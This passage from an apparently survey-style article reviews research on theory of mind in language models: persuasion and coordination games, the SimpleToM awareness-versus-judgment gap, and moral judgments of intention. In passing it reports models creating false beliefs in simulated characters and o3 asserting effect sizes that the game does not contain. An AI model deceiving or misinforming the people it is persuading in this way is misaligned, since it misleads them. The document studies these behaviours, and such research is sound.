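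They also describe the reactions of evaluators, who were not the people the replies were meant to persuade. Dönmez and Falenska (2026) show why this matters in *I understand your perspective*. They took 100 posts, each with a human reply that had won a delta, and had GPT-3.5 write another reply to each post. Three crowdworkers then judged which of the two was more likely to change the poster's view, and the majority chose GPT-3.5's in 83% of cases.

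The human reply had changed the poster's view, but nobody knows whether GPT-3.5's would have. The posts were all written before 2016, so it was too late to ask the posters. Dönmez and Falenska acknowledge that the crowdworkers could only speculate. The crowdworkers may have been reporting their own opinions, since they chose the reply they agreed with for 37 of the 42 posts where they agreed with only one.

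The paper's title quotes "I understand your perspective," a phrase the models often used to open their replies. A classifier detected expressions of trust like this one in nearly all the replies by GPT-3.5 and two other models, but seldom in the human replies that had won deltas. The phrase is weak evidence of theory of mind, because a model can write it to anyone, whatever their perspective.

Human replies that won deltas were more likely than other comments to share knowledge or point out interests and views in common with the poster. The models' replies did both less often than the winning replies. The crowdworkers preferred the models' replies, even though these had less of what seems to have persuaded the posters.

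### Predicting whether a reply will persuade

Predicting a poster's reaction is a more direct test of theory of mind than writing them a reply, although the answer is only a yes or no. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair were to the same post, but only one had won a delta. They showed the replies one at a time to eight models, including GPT-5.5, and asked each model to play the poster and decide whether the reply had changed its view.

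The models were right 54 to 59% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Kappa between the models and the posters ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5. Since the posts are old and public, the models may have seen some of them in training, along with the deltas, but if so, it evidently did not help much.

The researchers then asked the models to predict, as outside observers, how the poster would react, which is closer to an ordinary theory-of-mind question. All eight models became more likely to say that the reply had failed. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the poster, it wrongly accepted an unsuccessful reply in 37.6% of its judgments and wrongly rejected a successful one in 8.0%. As an observer, it made the first error in 8.6% of its judgments and the second in 38.2%, so its total error rate barely changed. Chen, Chen and Li suggest that a model playing the poster tends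 to give in to an argument addressed to it, much as chatbots tend to agree with their users.

The models also agreed with one another much more than with the posters, so they seem to share ideas about persuasion that don't fit these people. For example, posters were more likely to award a delta to a reply that brought in material far from their original post, while models favored replies that stayed close to it. Models also seemed to underrate purely emotional appeals, but only about 60 of the 6,032 replies relied on emotion alone.

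Low accuracy doesn't prove that the models lack theory of mind, because the post may not contain enough information to predict the result. Whether someone changes their mind can depend on their mood, their background or what they read earlier that day. Chen, Chen and Li compared the models with the posters, not with other people making the same prediction, so a perceptive person might also have done little better than chance.

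A delta is also a coarse measure. *Change My View?* (2026) points out that it can mark a complete reversal, a modified view or just an admission that the other person made some good points. A reply without a delta may also have begun to persuade a poster who changed their mind later in the conversation.

A model might win deltas from real posters without considering what each of them thought. Of the nine features of posts and replies that Chen, Chen and Li examined, reply length was the strongest positive predictor of a delta. A long reply with plenty of evidence can persuade many different people without its author having thought about any one of them.

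A better test would use two posts that express the same opinion for different reasons. One poster might want visitors to take off their shoes because of the dirt, and another because they hate having to ask. If a model replies to both, and each reply persuades the person it was written for more than it persuades the other, the model has probably used what it inferred about them. Persuasion games, such as the one in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), allow tighter control because the researchers decide what the other player knows and wants.

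## Acting on what others believe: persuasion and coordination tasks

In a well-designed game, a player who ignores what the other player knows, wants or does will usually lose. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that tests of language models need a task of this kind. They consider most benchmarks broken because they test literal theory of mind (predicting what someone will do) but not functional theory of mind (adapting to it). We usually assume that people who can predict an action can also adapt to it, for example that someone who knows an opponent is about to play rock will play paper.

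Riemer and colleagues had each model play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a program that made the same move every time. In a separate prompt, they asked the model to predict that move. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measured regret, which is how many fewer points per round a player earns than with the best possible play. A player who chooses at random averages 0 points a round, so its regret is 1.

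| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Qwen 32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 almost always predicted the opponent's move correctly, yet played no better than chance. Random play is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent because nobody can exploit it, but it makes little sense against one that has played rock for 50 rounds. The Qwen model played almost perfectly, even though it often predicted wrongly. Its regret rose to 0.91 when the opponent reacted to the model's moves.

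The high prediction scores are weak evidence that the model understood its opponent, because the prompt only required it to continue the record of past moves. A model can follow "rock, rock, rock" with another "rock" without considering the opponent at all. When Riemer and colleagues posed the prediction to Mixtral as a question, its accuracy fell to 59.6%. When it also reasoned step by step, its accuracy was 33.5%, about the same as guessing.

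Poor play may also have little to do with understanding others. In another test, the researchers told Llama 3 70B what the opponent was about to play, and the model's regret was still 0.24, about three times that of the learning program. The model didn't have to predict the opponent's move in this test, so its regret came from failing to choose the best response, such as paper against rock.

### Finding out what a listener wants

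*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a game in which the player has to learn about a listener before persuading them. In one round, the two discuss three proposals for AI policy. Each proposal may raise, lower or not affect safety, the speed of development and public trust. The player knows all nine effects and has to get the listener to choose proposal A. The listener knows only five of the effects, and likes, dislikes or doesn't care about each of safety, speed and trust.

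The persuader can send eight short messages to reveal effects or ask questions. The listener is a program that accepts what the persuader reveals and chooses the proposal that scores best on the information it has. It answers questions truthfully but gives no information unasked. If two proposals tie, it keeps its earlier choice.

Suppose the listener likes public trust, dislikes fast development and doesn't care about safety. At first it prefers C, which it knows would raise trust. The table follows the paper's example, but the scores are invented.

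| What the persuader has revealed | A | B | C | Listener's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A slows development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that C speeds it up | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also that B slows it down and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader wins by revealing two facts and withholding two others. Which facts those are depends on the listener, so a persuader who doesn't ask has to rely on luck. Suppose it reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating itself, and loses if it reveals either of the two it should withhold. Its chance of winning is then

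(7/9)<sup>n</sup> × [1 − 2(6/7)<sup>n</sup> + (5/7)<sup>n</sup>]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance that the remaining picks include both helpful ones. The result peaks at 7.5% with six facts.

Moore and colleagues compared 124 people with o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model that generates reasoning before it answers, in a persuasion game. In half the games, the persuader could see what the listener knew and wanted. The same team's follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, added OpenAI's o3. Each figure is based on about 200 games.

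| Persuader | Won, listener's mind hidden | Won, listener's mind revealed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 29% | 22% |
| o1-preview | about 18% | 78% |
| o3 | 6% | 65% |

The first paper reports that people scored "11% higher" than o1-preview in the hidden games (p = 0.006). This must mean percentage points, because a relative difference of 11% would make the scores 29% and 26%, which would not differ significantly over so few games. That puts o1-preview at about 18%, although the paper also reports a gain of 68% when the listener's mind was revealed, which would imply a score of 10% in the hidden games.

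In the revealed games, o1-preview could work out which facts to disclose, but in the hidden games it often didn't collect the information it needed to do so. The models Moore and colleagues tested asked about everything the listener knew and wanted in at most 23% of games, compared with about 40% for people. In its first message, o1-preview disclosed 2.3 facts on average, and people disclosed 0.5. People's win rate rose from zero after one message to 20% after three and 29% after eight, while the models' win rates barely rose with extra messages.

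Changing the instructions helped o1-preview win more of the hidden games. It won 80% when it chose its moves from a menu that listed asking and revealing as separate actions. In another version, it first saw an example of a well-played game and won 60%. Each version had only 20 games, but the gains were large. They suggest that o1-preview could use the answers to its questions once something led it to ask. This explanation doesn't fit GPT-4o or the Llama models, which won at most 20% of games even with the listener's mind revealed. Some of them asked many more questions in the new versions without winning more often, so they seem to have had trouble with planning too.

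Asking too few questions is only part of o3's problem. In the hidden games, it asked 4.7 questions on average, not far below people's 6.1, but it revealed 5.3 facts, while people revealed 2.5. In one game, it spent three messages praising proposal A for speeding up development and raising trust before it asked about the listener's preferences and learned that the listener disliked both effects. Later it claimed that some effects were three times as large as others, although the game doesn't assign sizes to effects.

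### Creating a belief without talking

People can also change someone's beliefs by controlling what that person sees. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) turned the Sally-Anne story into such a task. They put the model in a simulated building with several people and objects, and told it which beliefs to create.

For example, the model may have to make Olivia believe that the laptop is in the break room while she is in the cafeteria and the laptop is in reception. It can move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then take the laptop to reception. Olivia doesn't see the last move, so she still believes the laptop is in the break room. Harder tasks combine up to three such goals, some of them about what one person thinks another believes.

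There were 600 tasks, and 440 of them required at least one false belief. Forty people recruited online shared the same tasks, making one attempt at each by dragging people and objects around a screen. The models also took a question version of every task, in which they read a story that produced the required beliefs and had to answer every question about it correctly. The results for the 440 false-belief tasks were:

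| | Created the beliefs | Answered the questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| People | 54.8% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6% | 84.1% |

Sonnet, Opus and Gemini were much better at answering questions about false beliefs than at creating those beliefs, which is the gap that Riemer and colleagues describe. GPT-5 did about equally well at both. In 74 tasks it created the right beliefs but got the questions wrong, and in 62 it got the questions right but failed to create the beliefs. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may have prepared GPT-5 for tasks where it has to create beliefs. A model that acts can also choose a simple series of events to track, whereas the question version gives it a fixed story.

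Two older Claude Haiku models created the required false beliefs in only one task between them. Yet both achieved more than 80% of the goals that involved only true beliefs, about as many as people did. Everyone starts in the same room and sees what happens there, so a model can often create a true belief without tracking who is watching, but to create a false belief it has to keep someone from seeing something.

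GPT-5's lead over people doesn't mean it would beat them at MindGames. Slater's tasks state which beliefs to create, and the characters obey every instruction. Everything the characters know comes from events the model controls, so the model doesn't need to ask them anything. In this respect the tasks are more like the revealed games, which o1-preview already played better than people.

Models still do badly on some tasks in which each participant has private information. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) had models work together in a simulated household with limited communication. None of seven leading models completed any of the hardest tasks on all three attempts, although they averaged 45.0% on direct questions about beliefs. The researchers add harder tasks as models improve, so the zero completion rate doesn't show how models do on ordinary tasks.

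### Choosing the same word

Two people who can't communicate may still make the same choice if one option stands out and each expects the other to pick it. Such an option is called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) built a game in which the best choice depends on what each player knows about the other.

Two copies of a model receive different professions and the same four words, and they win if they pick the same word. In one scenario, one copy is a tailor, the other is a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches".

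| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | Stitches | It fits both jobs |
| The tailor knows the surgeon's job, but not the reverse | Scalpel | The surgeon has only their own job to go on, and the tailor knows this |
| Neither knows the other's job | Bicycle | It has nothing to do with either job |

Both players also learn from the prompt which of these situations they are in. In the second, the tailor has to avoid "fabric" and even "stitches", because the surgeon has no reason to think of a tailor.

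Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten scenarios, using three prompts that asked for different amounts of reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time when at least one player knew the other's job. Most of the other models, which were smaller, did so in only about 20 to 30% of games when just one player knew the other's job. This is only a little better than chance, since two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word one time in 16. Most failures happened because the player who knew more chose the word for their own job or the one that fitted both.

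When neither player knew the other's job, nearly every model failed unless prompted to consider what the other player knew. Even with that prompting, most scored only 10 to 30%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled without it.

Rocca and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro label the errors in the models' written reasoning. In one-sided games, models often lost track of what the other player knew, or ignored it. Many also described both players' knowledge correctly and still chose different words, so mistakes about the other player can't be the only cause of failure.

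Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, so its high scores may partly reflect a match between the scenarios and its own associations between words and jobs. The study has no human results, and people might not always agree with the expected answers. A tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list could guess that the other player is a surgeon and choose "stitches". If both players reasoned this way, they would win the game but get no credit for the expected choice.

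These results don't show that newer models have closed the gap in MindGames, because in these tests the players learn from the prompt who knows what and have no chance to ask. o3 did worse than o1-preview in the hidden games of MindGames, but it dates from April 2025, so its score is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### What winning and losing can show

A model can win MindGames by misunderstanding the listener. In one hidden game, o1-preview argued for proposal A but conceded that proposal C had the advantage of raising public trust. The listener disliked public trust and so turned against C. o1-preview asked what the listener wanted only after it had won.

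People are also easier to persuade than the program. In the follow-up study, human listeners were assigned preferences and offered a bonus for choosing the proposal that best matched them. When the preferences were hidden from the persuaders, o3 won 51% of 43 games and human persuaders won 34% of 44, a difference that could be due to chance. o3 asked an average of only 0.4 questions per game. The program would have chosen o3's proposal in 2% of those games if it had received the same facts.

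Some of this difference comes from the rules. In a tie, the program keeps its first choice, but a person may switch to please the other player. People can also say what they want without being asked, or respond to an argument that the program would ignore. The researchers conclude that o3 can persuade people without the kind of theory of mind that the hidden games require. The evidence that o3 lacks this ability comes from its losses to the program, not its success with people, and the researchers acknowledge that those losses could also reflect limited planning or difficulty with such an uncooperative partner.

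Even asking the right questions may reflect a general habit of collecting information before acting. Moore and colleagues rewrote the hidden game so that the player needed an automated system to approve an experiment with rare metals. They kept the same structure but avoided words like "think" and "believe" in the instructions. In this version, o1-preview asked for all the necessary information more often than it did when the prompt described another player. A program that checks a database before filling in a form also collects information before acting, and it does so without a theory of mind.

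Losing is just as hard to interpret. People won only 22% of MindGames even when they could see what the listener knew and wanted, and some never won at all. Moore and colleagues suspect that many had trouble following the instructions, and a player may need to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information. When Slater and colleagues piloted their task as text, people did so badly that the researchers built the drag-and-drop version.

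Nobody concludes from this that the participants lack theory of mind, and the same caution should apply to models. But o1-preview can't have misunderstood the whole game, since it won 78% of the revealed games. The instructions didn't say that the listener would answer questions honestly, so the model may not have seen the point of asking. Moore and colleagues tested this by adding a hint to ask questions and expect truthful answers. The model asked more often, but its results did not improve.

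## From knowing what someone believes to judging what they did

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of the complications of a game like MindGames. Each story is two sentences long and comes with three linked questions: whether a person is aware of a fact, what that person will do next, and whether what they did was reasonable.

### Three questions about a can of chips

In one story, the chips in a can of Pringles are moldy. Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier.

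| Question | Options | Official answer | What the respondent has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Mary likely to be aware of the mold? | Yes, no | No | Realize that she can't see into a sealed can |
| What will she likely do next? | Pay for the chips, report the moldy chips | Pay | Realize that she has no reason to report mold she doesn't know about |
| She pays and does not report the mold. How would you describe her behavior? | Reasonable, not reasonable | Reasonable | Judge her by what she knew, not by what the reader knows |

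Gu and colleagues had four language models write 3,600 stories about ten kinds of situation, and kept the 1,147 that none of three human checkers rejected. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "believes", so a model being tested has to work out who knows what from ordinary knowledge about cans, suitcases or locked phones.

They first published results in October 2024 and later added newer models. Guessing would get 50% on each question.

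| Model | Awareness | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The first three were among the strongest models of 2024 that answered without thinking. All three scored above 95% on awareness and below 25% on judgment. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* says the frontier models in this study also scored below 50% on behavior, but among the strongest models only GPT-4o did.

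Judgment scores this far below 50% can't come from guessing. Llama called an unaware person's ordinary action unreasonable nine times out of ten, as if Mary, for example, knew about the mold. Psychologists call this kind of mistake, in which one's own knowledge distorts a judgment about someone else, the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 shows no sign of it on a direct question about a false belief. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it put nearly all the probability on the container where the character believed an object was. Yet it called most of the unaware people in SimpleToM unreasonable.

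Thinking helped some models much more than others. On behavior, GPT-5 only tied with Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024 that doesn't think before answering. OpenAI's o1, the successor to o1-preview, scored 58.8%, and 60.2% at high reasoning effort.

### Prompts that close the gap

Gu and colleagues then tried adding hints to the prompt. Each cell gives the score for behavior, then judgment.

| Added to the prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
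|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.5 / 15.3 | 58.2 / 10.0 | 67.0 / 24.9 |
| An instruction to think step by step | 62.8 / 39.2 | 57.2 / 35.2 | 77.2 / 39.4 |
| The awareness question and the model's own answer to it | 82.8 / 42.2 | 89.5 / 25.8 | 96.9 / 84.1 |
| An instruction to think step by step about what each person is aware of | 87.4 / 86.7 | 87.5 / 79.9 | 92.7 / 77.8 |
| Both the awareness answer and the instruction about awareness | 93.5 / 94.7 | 94.9 / 90.7 | 96.9 / 96.5 |

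General reasoning often failed because the model considered the danger but not who knew about it. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbor sees her carrying it to the community garden. Thinking step by step, GPT-4o wrote that the neighbor's main concern would be safety and predicted a call to animal control. When given the instruction about awareness, it noted that the neighbor didn't know about the snake and would probably offer to help carry the toolbox.

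The usual interpretation is that these models can work out what someone believes, but don't use that belief to answer other questions unless reminded. *Applying theory of mind* (Gu, 2024) argues that a robust model should do well without reminders. A developer could add the instruction about awareness to every prompt, since it doesn't mention any particular person or fact, but then the developer would have noticed that awareness matters, rather than the model.

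Other prompts about perspective have a similar effect. In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026), Llama 3 70B answered 96.8% of SimpleToM's awareness questions correctly but 75.6% of its behavior questions. Prompting the model to take the character's perspective before answering raised its behavior score to 93.0%.

A reminder could also work just by bringing up the topic of awareness, whatever belief it supplies. Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-ToM*, tested this on Jev, a model that chooses from listed options instead of writing text. On 200 of SimpleToM's behavior questions, they got these results:

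| Added to the prompt | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.0% |
| The awareness question, without an answer | 80.5% |
| The awareness question and Jev's own answer | 88.5% |
| The awareness question and the opposite answer | 75.5% |

The question alone produced about two-thirds of the gain. Jev's own answers were right 91% of the time, so the opposite answer was usually a false statement that the person knew. If Jev had relied on that statement, it should have predicted that Mary would report the mold. Jev still did better with the opposite answer than with no reminder, though it may have disregarded a claim that didn't fit the story.

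The gap also has a less favorable interpretation. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) found in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* that GPT-4o's predictions of what people would do often didn't fit its own inferences about their mental states. They conclude that it has no consistent model of how mental states cause behavior. If so, GPT-4o answers the two questions about Mary separately, and a reminder supplies a missing connection rather than prompting the model to use one it already has.

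### The right answer is always the same

In every SimpleToM story, the person is unaware, so a model that always answered "no" to the awareness question would score 100%. Llama 2 did well on the faux pas test in a similar way, by assuming ignorance every time. This may explain why Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models in the study, got 91.8% on awareness while the 3B version got 62.1%.

The behavior and judgment questions have the same weakness. Of the 12 models that Chung and colleagues tested on part of SimpleToM, OpenJev-0.6B did best on these questions, getting 83.5% right. It got only 3.7% of the awareness questions right, so it said that nearly everyone knew the hidden fact, then answered most of the behavior and judgment questions as if they didn't. Most people who take chips to a cashier pay for them, so a model can predict that Mary will pay without considering what she knows.

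Gu and colleagues left out stories in which the person knows the truth, because a model could then answer from the facts alone. That is a good reason not to use such stories by themselves, but it would be useful to pair each one with a version in which the person doesn't know the truth. If Mary had opened the can and seen the mold, all three answers should change, so a model that always gave the same answer would fail half the time.

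### Measuring the gap across benchmarks

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* subtracts a model's accuracy on applied questions from its accuracy on explicit ones. The October 2026 study covers four benchmarks but only three fairly small open-weight models, which were already one to two years old. Hi-ToM has no separate applied questions, so it has no gap to report. The gaps on the other three, in percentage points, were:

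| Model | SimpleToM | OpenToM | DynToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.0 | 8.5 | −7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9 | 5.2 | 13.7 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 63.6 | −0.8 | 4.9 |

These models scored low on both kinds of question in OpenToM and DynToM, so the small gaps there don't show that they apply beliefs well. Many of the applied questions also don't involve predicting what a person will do or judging whether they acted well. For example, one OpenToM question is about how full someone thinks a basket is after a scarf is removed from it, and one DynToM question is about how a hotel employee's belief changes over five scenes.

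The researchers compared three kinds of help. One was the reminder that Gu and colleagues used. Another was an answered example, which for SimpleToM was one behavior question from the same family of stories. The third was brief adaptation, in which they trained a small set of added weights on that example for three steps, then reset them before the next question. Llama's scores on SimpleToM show how differently these worked:

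| Help given to Llama 3.1 8B | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 26.2% |
| Brief adaptation | 37.1% | 26.4% |
| Reminder | 63.2% | 34.0% |
| Answered example | 66.0% | 14.0% |
| Reminder and brief adaptation | 69.7% | 33.7% |

The reminder and the answered example each recovered about half of what Llama was missing on behavior, and adaptation added little. The example made Llama and Qwen worse at judgment, with Qwen falling from 74.0% to 45.4%, but it raised GPT-oss from 3.1% to 26.8%. The example was an answered behavior question, so it showed which action to expect without showing how to evaluate one.

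Reminding a model what the characters believe doesn't always help. On DynToM, researchers gave the models a table of the correct mental states in every scene, and Llama's overall score rose only from 19.7% to 22.0%. Its main difficulty there must be something other than recalling what the characters believed.

The size of the gap also depends on how researchers determine a model's answer. Qwen2.5-7B scored 23.4% on judgment when Gu and colleagues had it reply with the letter of an option. It scored 74.0% in this study, where the researchers used the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. Llama 3.1 8B's score instead fell from 54.6% with letters to 26.2% with probabilities. Qwen's 50.6-point difference is larger than the gain from any of the remedies on SimpleToM.

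### Whether the gap persists in the newest models

The gap persists in 2026 models that answer with little or no thinking. On the part of SimpleToM that Chung and colleagues used, GPT-5.6 Luna at low reasoning effort got 87.2% on awareness and 31.0% on behavior and judgment combined. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with thinking off, got 90.2% and 55.4%. Both models had to answer with only the label of an option.

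These studies don't show whether the gap persists in the leading models of late 2026 when they think at length. The most recent flagship model with separate scores for all three questions is GPT-5, from August 2025, which scored 34 points lower on behavior than on awareness and 58 points lower on judgment. Newer models may well do better, given how much thinking helps with nested beliefs in HopToM. But o1 and GPT-5 also think before they answer, and both had large gaps.

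### What free answers might change

These questions all list their answer options, and the list may cause some of the errors on behavior questions. The option "Report the moldy chips" mentions the mold again and suggests that Mary could report it. If the question only asked what she will do next, a model might write that she pays, because that is what shoppers do at a cashier. An open-ended format would hardly change the awareness question, which already mentions the mold and asks for a yes or no. Open-ended questions would therefore probably narrow the gap between awareness and behavior, although some of the improvement might come from familiar routines rather than from using Mary's belief.

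Open-ended questions could help or hurt a model when it judges an action. The model could write that paying was reasonable because Mary couldn't have known, which would be better evidence than choosing "reasonable". It could also write that paying would be wrong only if she knew. That answer shows that the model understands why awareness matters, but like GPT-4's "unclear" in the faux pas test, it would get no credit under strict scoring.

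Prompting models to write out their reasoning step by step before choosing an answer raised judgment scores by 14 to 25 points. This is the closest evidence on the effect of removing the answer options, but it doesn't isolate that effect because the models could still see them. The gap could also be wider when a model has to act on a belief that no question mentions, since most models did worse at creating false beliefs than at answering questions about them.

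### How much care to expect

Whether someone acted reasonably depends on what they knew and how much care they should have taken. A strict judge could agree that Mary didn't know about the mold and still think shoppers should check what they buy. That would be harsh when the can is sealed, but other stories leave more room for disagreement.

In one scenario, William has an infected spider bite on his stomach, and a coworker invites him to a beach volleyball tournament, expecting him to accept enthusiastically. Claude 3.5 Sonnet considered that the coworker might not know about the bite but still called the behavior unreasonable, saying the coworker should have allowed for reasons to decline, "regardless of awareness of the specific issue". Claude got no credit, although its answer reflects a view about how considerate people should be and not necessarily a failure to track what the coworker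 knew.

The human checkers confirmed that each hidden fact was unexpected and hard to notice, and that each action fitted what the person knew, but they weren't asked whether the action was reasonable. Gu and colleagues also collected human answers to all three questions for 50 of the stories. People's accuracy dropped much less from the awareness question to the judgment question than the models' did. This supports the official answers in general, but not for every story.

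The wording of the judgment question may also encourage a harsh verdict, because describing Mary as having paid and not reported the moldy chips can sound as if she knew about them. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings, such as asking whether she was wrong to pay, and none of the three models they tested scored above 30%. But all the alternative questions they published still contrast what she did with what she would have done if she had known.

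High standards of care can't explain the whole gap. The behavior question doesn't ask for an evaluation, and GPT-4o, Llama 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all did at least 30 points worse on it than on the awareness question. Someone who thought Mary was careless should still think so after being reminded that she didn't know about the mold, yet that reminder raised Claude's judgment score from 24.9% to 84.1%. With both hints, all three models scored above 90%. So most of their harsh judgments probably came from overlooking the person's ignorance, unless the hints revealed which answer the researchers wanted.

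A clearer test would vary both knowledge and care, as some studies of blame for accidental harm do. In one version Mary would know about the mold, in another she would have no way of knowing, and in a third she would overlook a broken seal. A model that considers both knowledge and care should condemn her in the first version, excuse her in the second, and explain in the third how carefully a shopper should check.

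## Intention and belief in models' moral judgements

The people in SimpleToM's stories all act without knowing about a hidden problem. To measure how much weight a judge gives to beliefs, researchers also need stories about people who intend harm but fail to cause it, and psychologists have a standard design for this.

### Four versions of a cup of coffee

Grace and a friend are touring a chemical plant. Grace makes coffee, and her friend asks for sugar. There is white powder in a container by the machine, and Grace stirs some into her friend's cup. Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007) used stories like this one in *The Neural Basis of the Interaction between Theory of Mind and Moral Judgment*. They varied what Grace believes about the powder and what it really is, which gives four versions:

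| What Grace believes | It is sugar, and the friend is fine | It is poison, and the friend dies |
|---|---|---|
| It is sugar | Harmless act | Accidental harm |
| It is poison | Attempted harm | Intentional harm |

When belief and outcome agree, a judge who considers only beliefs will reach the same verdict as one who considers only outcomes. The two will disagree about accidental and attempted harm. The judge who considers only outcomes will condemn Grace for the accidental poisoning and excuse her for the failed one, and the other will do the opposite.

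Adults condemn attempted harm even though nobody gets hurt. Young and colleagues scanned people's brains during the task and looked at a region above and behind the right ear that earlier studies had linked to thinking about beliefs. This region responded most strongly to attempted harm, where Grace's belief is the only reason to blame her.

### How much intention matters to people

Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues' review of the psychological research, *Mental States* (2026), shows that the weight people give to intention depends partly on what they are judging, so there is no single human weighting for a model to match. When people judge how wrong an act was, they consider mainly what the person wanted and believed, so a failed poisoning seems about as wrong as a successful one. Blame and punishment depend more on what happened. People blame and punish the same reckless act more if it does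 serious damage, partly because a bad result makes them think the person was careless. A researcher who asked a model how wrong an act was, and compared its answers with human ratings of blame, could therefore find a difference even if the model judged exactly as people do.

The attention people pay to mental states in moral judgments also varies across cultures. Kupfer and colleagues describe a comparison of ten societies in which people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine paid more attention to mental states than people in eight small-scale societies with close kinship ties. But judgments also varied between scenarios within every society, so the results don't support a simple division of cultures by whether they care about intentions.

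Early studies suggested that intention matters less when people judge disgusting acts, such as breaking a taboo about food or sex, than when they judge harmful ones. In newer studies, which gave participants equally clear information about intention in both cases, it mattered equally, even in Iran, where purity is an important moral value. The law is less consistent about intention. Murder requires a guilty state of mind, but in many places a shopkeeper who sells alcohol to a minor is guilty whatever they believed about the customer's age.

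People can also recognize an innocent intention but give it little weight. Participants distracted by a second task can still tell that a harm was accidental, but they judge it more harshly. This is similar to the SimpleToM results, in which models correctly identified that Mary was unaware of the mold but still called her behavior unreasonable. The cause may be different, since the models had no second task.

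Young children show a similar gap. In *False Belief Understanding and Moral Judgment in Young Children*, Ochoa, Rodini and Moses (2022) told stories to 64 four- and five-year-olds. In one, Bobby finds a kitten in a bucket and a skunk in a bin, and says he wants to make Jacob happy. The animals swap places while Bobby is away, so he offers Jacob the skunk by mistake. Other children heard a version in which Bobby wants to upset Jacob and accidentally offers him the kitten.

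Five-year-olds who understood Bobby's mistake judged him by what he had meant to do. Four-year-olds who understood it generally didn't, and they judged his intentions no better than those who hadn't understood. In a second, simpler study with 109 children, four-year-olds who understood the false belief could use it to judge intentions, but children of both ages still had trouble deciding whether Bobby deserved a treat or a timeout. Whether or not they had understood the false belief, 39% of the reasons they gave for their choice mentioned a mental state, compared with 88% of adults' reasons. Understanding a false belief apparently helps children judge fairly, but it isn't enough.

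### Matching people's verdicts without matching their weights

No study of recent models seems to have used all four versions of a story like Grace's. Several studies have varied related factors, and their results suggest that models can agree with people about many cases while weighing the facts differently.

An early study, *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), collected stories from 24 cognitive science papers and labeled each with the factors the original researchers had varied, such as whether someone broke a norm or whether the harm was avoidable. Newer models agreed with people more often overall, but they weighed the factors quite differently than people did. This is possible because the factors often occur together. If the characters who cause harm in a set of stories are always the same ones who intend it, a model that considers only outcomes will give the same verdicts as one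 that considers only intentions.

*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) compared GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 with people on ten scenarios in which an action does some good and some harm. People rated the action less acceptable, and the harm more intentional, when the harm was avoidable and was a means to the good result instead of a side effect. The models' ratings followed a similar pattern. However, the two models agreed more on whether the action was acceptable (a correlation of 0.63) than on whether the person intended the harm (0.30), although the judgement about intention is supposed to help justify the one about acceptability.

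In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) found something similar with 22 more recent models, although they didn't vary intention. They used dilemmas such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages, then added a detail about the consequences, the victims' suffering or the decision-maker's relationship to the victims. On average, the models shifted most when the prompt spelled out the consequences. The 132 people in a survey shifted most when the victims were close to them, becoming 12 percentage points more willing to break the rule, compared with 8 points when the consequences were spelled out.

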